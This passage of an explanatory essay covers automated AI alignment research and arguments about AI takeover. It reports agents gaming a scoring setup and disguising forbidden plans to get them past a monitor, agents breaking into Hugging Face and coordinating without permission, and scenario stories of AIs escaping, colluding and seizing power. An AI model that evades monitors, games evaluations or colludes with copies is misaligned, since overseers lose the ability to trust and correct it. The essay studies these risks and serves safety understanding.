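Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Of two methods the agents found, one also worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other failed on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also say the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

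### The experiment with ten alignment failures

The second experiment is broader and more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (disguising a harmful request to get a model to comply).

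For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small openly available model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could build on each other's results, and they continued until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours.

The agents' score combined three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests would score 40 percent, while the ordinary average would be 57. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero, whatever its results on the others. Combining tests matters because the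 agents' methods did not generalise when the agents worked on only one.

A separate AI monitor checked each method before it ran. Agents could not train on the tests, copy the behaviour of a more capable model, or use a larger model to produce data. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they improved behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is some evidence for Collier's view that lessons carry over from weaker systems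 to stronger ones, although none of these models was capable of a takeover.

The comparison with people was less fair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human ideas averaged 20 percent. However, Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The fairest conclusion is that agents can search through many methods much more cheaply than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

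Another part of the experiment more closely resembles the situation in the one-try argument. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best training set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

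So a weaker AI can improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least when the difference in ability is small. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the stronger one had already received some alignment training. The comparison also favours Claude Sonnet 5 because it was working to improve scores on the same kind of Petri audit that the researchers used.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised forbidden plans to get them past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents often described what they were doing in their written reasoning, and agents that cheated more carefully might not.

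The experiment did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods harmed abilities that nobody measured. It also covered only failures that already have tests. Most importantly, people had already decided what counted as success. Someone who agrees with Soares could accept every result and still expect the trained behaviour to fail when a much more capable system faces situations unlike the tests.

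### Work that is easy to score and work that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why these successes may not extend to the rest of alignment research. It contrasts crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones, where it is less clear what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

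They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. They argue that the final estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing this research is trying to sabotage it. Developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to infer its aims from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Deciding how much that evidence proves is a fuzzy task.

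Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten tests would each miss a scheming AI half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand cases. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them useless, all ten will miss it about once in ten cases. Passing all ten tests would then be about a hundred times weaker as evidence against scheming than it appeared.

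Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI researchers' mistakes may be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model also share blind spots. Some of their mistakes may be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

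Most sciences eventually correct errors of judgement through further experiments, and alignment research can too, as long as its failures are survivable. If a mistaken safety estimate leads a company to release an AI able to take over, the correction comes too late. This gives the one-try argument some support that doesn't depend on a sharp break. Even if capability rose smoothly and every generation passed its tests, developers could still carry the same undetected error into a system able to take over.

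Bowkis and colleagues show how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. They suggest two possible remedies. One is to train automated researchers on tasks that people can check and hope that their skill extends to tasks that people can't, but nobody can easily tell whether it has. The other is to break difficult judgements into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim so that a person has to assess only the decisive point. Such methods don't yet deal well with evidence whose errors are related.

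This also explains why automation may speed up capability research more than alignment research. A company can often tell within hours whether a change makes a model better at coding, but no test directly measures whether a superhuman AI would betray its developers. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of capability research and 40 percent of alignment research is easy to score, and that AI does this part 20 times as fast while the rest continues at its old pace. Capability research would then become about 4.2 times as fast, and alignment research about 1.6 times as fast.

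The time each test takes makes the difference larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that serious failures in more advanced systems may appear only after days of independent work. An agent could run 144 half-hour tests in the time one three-day test takes. They expect alignment research to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, goes further and argues that this difference, together with oversight that breaks down as AI does more of the work, could lead to a failure nobody can recover from.

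Lermen's conclusion doesn't follow from the difference in speed alone. Alignment research doesn't have to advance as fast as capability research, as long as it solves the problems of each generation before the next one arrives. Developers could also wait for alignment research to catch up, or give it a larger share of their AI researchers and hardware. But neither happens automatically, and a company that judges its progress by what is easy to measure may not notice it needs to wait.

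There has already been one such warning. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic said its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours it missed, including a hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. Automated researchers can now work on reducing those behaviours, as they did with the ten failures in the August experiment. But Anthropic could add these tests only because the behaviour first appeared in models too weak for it to be fatal.

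## What does each camp conclude about takeover risk?

To take over the world, an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, needs a motive and a large enough advantage over everyone who would resist, including other AIs. It also needs the means to act in the physical world, because its hardware depends on power stations and chip factories that people could otherwise switch off.

People who think automated research preserves the classic argument expect the feedback loop to give an AI system the advantage needed for a takeover, and expect the system to gain the means to carry it out soon after. Those who think automated research changes the argument expect several companies to advance at a similar pace, and they think slow physical work will leave time to respond.

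Automated research affects AI motives mainly by letting an AI pass corrupted aims to its successors. It doesn't explain why an AI would want power to begin with. Collier doubts that training an AI to superhuman technical ability will also make it superhuman at long-term planning, or that either ability must come with power-seeking. If she is right, an AI that excels at machine-learning research might still be bad at planning a takeover. Her doubt about planning seems weaker for systems that run research projects for weeks, since that work requires planning.

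### Do the gains stay in one place?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would have the improved AI than about whether AI would improve AI. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the rest. He thought fairly simple algorithms could improve on the human brain, so a project would not have to collect crucial components from across the economy. He also thought the parts of a general intelligence would work much better in one mind than as separate AIs around the world.

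Hanson expected explosive growth, but with the gains spread more widely. As Christiano recalls it, Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) has AI systems doubling their own productivity within a few weeks, some years after the first brain emulations.

Language models give both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. A single network performs a huge range of tasks, much as Yudkowsky expected. But building one requires a whole civilisation's writing and chips from a worldwide supply chain, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

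In 2022, Christiano expected firms to keep sharing research much as they already did. He thought important innovations would cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a secret twofold saving equals about seven and a half months of ordinary algorithmic progress, a tenfold saving about two years, and a hundredfold saving more than four. He thought a takeoff within weeks, or one led by a small team, was very unlikely. In his reading, MIRI expected AI to make improvements so unlike ordinary research that other laboratories could not use them.

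So far, automated research has matched Christiano's picture better, because it produces training recipes, data and code that would work on anyone's chips. But companies may keep these secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. A company whose research is mostly done by AI may also have fewer employees who could take its ideas to a rival.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, with one three months ahead. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times as fast, and its rival does the same three months later. In those three months the leader does what would have taken 30 months at the old pace, while the rival does three months' work, so the gap grows from three months of progress to 30, even though the rival still reaches each point only three months after the leader.

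The table varies this example. In every case the leader starts three months ahead and speeds up first.

| What happens next | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| The rival also speeds up tenfold, three months later | 30 |
| Limited compute holds both to a threefold speed-up | 9 |
| The rival always copies what the leader knew a month ago | 10 |
| The rival has sold half its chips and speeds up only fivefold | 75 |
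| The rival never speeds up | 111 |
| Both speed up tenfold, but each returns to the old pace after six months | 3 |

Leaks can remove most of a lead if the rival has the chips to use what it learns. A stolen model may be more useful than a stolen training recipe, because the thief can immediately use it for research.

Chip purchases have the opposite effect. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, told Filan in episode *50* of the AXRP podcast that if one company's AI is much better, each chip is worth more to that company than to its rivals, so it might be able to buy theirs. The table's figure of 75 months leaves out whatever the leader gains from the extra chips. A rival that understood what was happening might refuse to sell, though its investors might disagree.

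In the last row, the gap grows to 30 months and then almost disappears when the rival hits the same limit. The leader's large advantage lasts only a few months, so its value depends on what the leader can do in that time.

Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, the leading developer's closest rival is at most four months behind, though unreleased models could make the true gap larger. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. A small lead today could therefore become very large without a special breakthrough.

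A 40-month lead might not be decisive. Older systems might still defend a country's computer networks well enough, and the leader's extra progress might be in areas that matter little in a conflict. The calculation supports Yudkowsky's view of how large a lead could become, but Hanson and Christiano have the better case on how easily it could be lost.

### Two stories about a takeover

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a takeover by a single system, Sable. During sixteen hours of thinking, Sable finds that it wants new skills, can update its own weights to get them, and can escape from its data centre. It then takes over within months. The story assumes that Sable's ability has jumped beyond what its developers' safeguards can handle, that it can operate outside the company, and that engineered biology will work well enough. Collier asks why every copy of Sable would stay perfectly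 aligned with the others throughout.

*AI 2027* begins with many AI systems doing research inside one leading company. They speed up research until one generation, Agent-4, is secretly misaligned and helps to build the next. Agent-4 stays inside the company rather than escaping. Lifland told Filan that an escaped AI would soon fall behind, since the leading companies control most of the chips, and that every attempt to spread would increase its risk of getting caught. An AI that stays can use the company's hardware and gradually win the trust of its managers and then of the government.

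The AIs also acquire the means to take over differently. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, but the AIs spend the next two years directing people to build robots and factories, which then build more. The United States and China allow this because each fears falling behind. The AIs release a biological weapon only in 2030, when they can survive without people. Lifland thinks humanity would have lost control by the end of 2027, long before most people noticed anything wrong.

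*AI 2027* is the better guide to how automated research could lead to takeover, because its AIs gain their advantage by doing research that produces better AIs. Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, improves itself little until people have already lost. Evidence that AI is improving gradually and in public counts against Sable's sudden jump. It counts less against *AI 2027*, in which people see the AIs at work and give them more power because they are useful.

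But *AI 2027* depends on one company having a clear lead. Lifland said the authors assumed this partly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. He now expects a closer race, and thinks they could have foreseen it because no single company was going to have most of the compute. A closer race would give each company's AI less influence and let rival systems watch for rogue behaviour, but it could also push companies to take more risks. Lifland suspects that one company might still win most of the government's trust, and with it most of the influence.

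### Do a million copies count as one actor?

A leading company could run millions of AI researchers, but they might all be copies of a few models. Whether the copies count as one actor or many depends on their goals. If they all aim for the same state of the world, they have little reason to fight. If each seeks power for itself, their goals conflict even when their weights are identical, because "itself" refers to a different system for each copy. Filan raised this problem about Agent-4 and its successor, Agent-5. The problem doesn't arise in the story because Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

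Copies are also poor checks on each other. Suppose 1,000 agents learn of a plot and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret less than once in 20,000 cases. If they all make the same choice, it stays secret 99 times in 100. Real copies would fall in between, since they see different information and work on different tasks.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through a makeshift message board. This is good evidence that copies can cooperate without permission, but weaker evidence that they would stay united through a long struggle for power, because the agents were all working on similar short tests.

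For defence, it is safer to treat copies of one model as a single actor. It is harder to predict whether AIs from different companies would cooperate. Lifland thinks several misaligned AIs probably could, but that this depends on how similar their goals are. In *AI 2027*, the rival American and Chinese AIs agree to create a joint successor that serves both, and humanity loses.

AI might also gain control without anyone planning a takeover. In the discussion after Collier's review, one commenter compared AI to a population of genetically enhanced people who get a little more capable each year. They would gradually earn more of the top jobs and own more of the wealth, and no single generation would seize power. The commenter thought people could correct mistakes along the way.

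Another participant replied that people might pass the point of no return long before they noticed. Five years earlier, relatively little stock-market value had depended on AI, but commenters were already citing the danger to share prices as a reason not to stop developing it. This is a good argument against assuming that slow change is automatically reversible, but it doesn't show that correction will fail, since societies have restricted profitable industries before.

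### Acting in the physical world

Collier calls taking over the world a "two-place function", meaning that success depends on the world as well as the AI. The same system might succeed against a world with weak computer security and fail against one with good monitoring and vaccines ready to manufacture. So no single level of intelligence is enough for takeover. She expects a wide range of abilities at which AI surpasses human experts but still can't overcome humanity on its own, and thinks the outcome in that range depends heavily on how people respond.

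Her main example is biology. The engineered organisms in MIRI's stories might fail because there is too little data or because simulations aren't accurate enough. The biologists she consulted were all extremely sceptical that anyone could engineer such organisms without many rounds of slow experiments.

Automated machine-learning research would not remove that delay directly, because cells would not grow faster even if AI software improved ten times as fast. Suppose a weapon needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and building on the last. A company or AI with a three-month lead could finish only six rounds before its rivals caught up with its present ability. A more capable AI might need fewer rounds, though, just as a better machine-learning researcher needs fewer training runs.

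One reply to Collier is that an AI can start with the abilities it has, use them to get money, equipment and human help, and then use those to get more. *AI 2027* adds that the AI can wait. If governments are eager to build robot factories for it, slow physical work affects when the takeover happens more than whether it succeeds.

Attack may also need less physical work than defence. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Progress in fields that favour defenders could even make the world more stable.

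Collier's argument is strong against the claim that any superintelligence could take over as soon as it exists. It is less reassuring if people spend the extra time connecting AI to more of the economy.

### How likely is a takeover?

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high (for example, 1 to 40 percent). He believes several leading safety researchers, including Christiano, broadly share this view. MacAskill is more optimistic than they are, and has given his own range as 1 to 10 percent.

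His view of the software feedback loop explains some of that optimism. His best guess is that full automation of AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20 percent. He wants society to try many measures at once, including ways to slow an explosion.

MacAskill gave the range in reply to a criticism by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had read MacAskill's short review of the book as a case for racing ahead. Bensinger argued that racing would be safe only if four doubtful claims were all true: alignment is fairly easy with AI's help, there is enough time to do it, the least careful companies behave well or get stopped, and whoever builds superintelligence uses it wisely. He thought it hard to be more than 90 percent sure of all four, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin, a risk nobody would accept when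 putting their family on a plane.

MacAskill replied that he does want the option of slowing down, but he and Bensinger still disagreed about the odds. MacAskill's range includes a 10 percent chance of ruin, so Bensinger's argument about the plane is a strong reason for caution but doesn't support the claim that doom is nearly certain. Bensinger bases that claim on the alignment problem itself. He compares a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the alignment work done before superintelligence, including work by AI, will fall short.

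If the three conditions for takeover (motive, advantage and means) are equally likely, each given that the ones before it hold, then a 1 percent risk of takeover corresponds to a probability of about 22 percent for each condition. A 40 percent risk corresponds to about 74 percent for each, and a 95 percent risk to more than 98 percent. People who disagree moderately about each condition can therefore reach very different estimates of the total risk, but to be nearly certain of takeover, they have to be almost sure of all three.

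But the conditions may depend on each other. A sufficiently capable AI might gain an advantage and then use it to get the means, in which case most of the uncertainty is about motive. If the chance of motive were 90 percent and the other two conditions followed almost automatically, the chance of takeover would be close to 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares reason roughly this way, and gradual progress weakens their case mainly by making advantage and means less likely to follow automatically. Harms, in his exchange with Collier, agreed that their book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but he still thinks it makes a good case that the danger is extreme.

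Estimates of takeover risk also include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill *all* humans at below 50 percent, because keeping some alive would take very few of its resources and it might care about them slightly.

### When people use AI to seize power

A perfectly obedient AI could still help a few people take over, and good alignment would make it more useful to them. Chan and colleagues warn that the checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Automated research could end that balance by turning a small lead into a large one.

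They describe several ways this could happen. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, perhaps in cyberspace. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate with it. An AI trained to obey would fire on a crowd or carry out an illegal order, which soldiers and officials can refuse to do. Chan and colleagues cite *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought.

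This danger may arise earlier than an AI takeover because it doesn't require superintelligence, or an AI that could defeat humanity alone. A small group might already control soldiers, money or a government, and need AI only to extend that control. The lead calculation also gives rivals a reason to act first. A country that expects to go from three months behind to 30 months behind may decide to threaten or attack while it still can.

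Some measures against AI takeover could make this risk worse. Putting all advanced AI research into one closely guarded project would leave fewer systems to monitor and reduce the pressure to race. But whoever ran that project would have no rival of similar strength, which MacAskill cites as a reason to be wary of extreme centralisation. Lifland told Filan that several competing companies would make concentrated power less likely, though a company favoured by a government might still crush the rest.

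Chan and colleagues suggest safeguards that don't depend on many competing developers. Governments could require AI systems to follow the law, publish the instructions that govern their own systems, and give citizens' groups access to AI good enough to detect abuses. A rule that AI must refuse unlawful orders might restore some of the protection soldiers and officials now provide. The rule would work only if developers could train models to keep refusing under pressure from the people who control them, which is an alignment problem.
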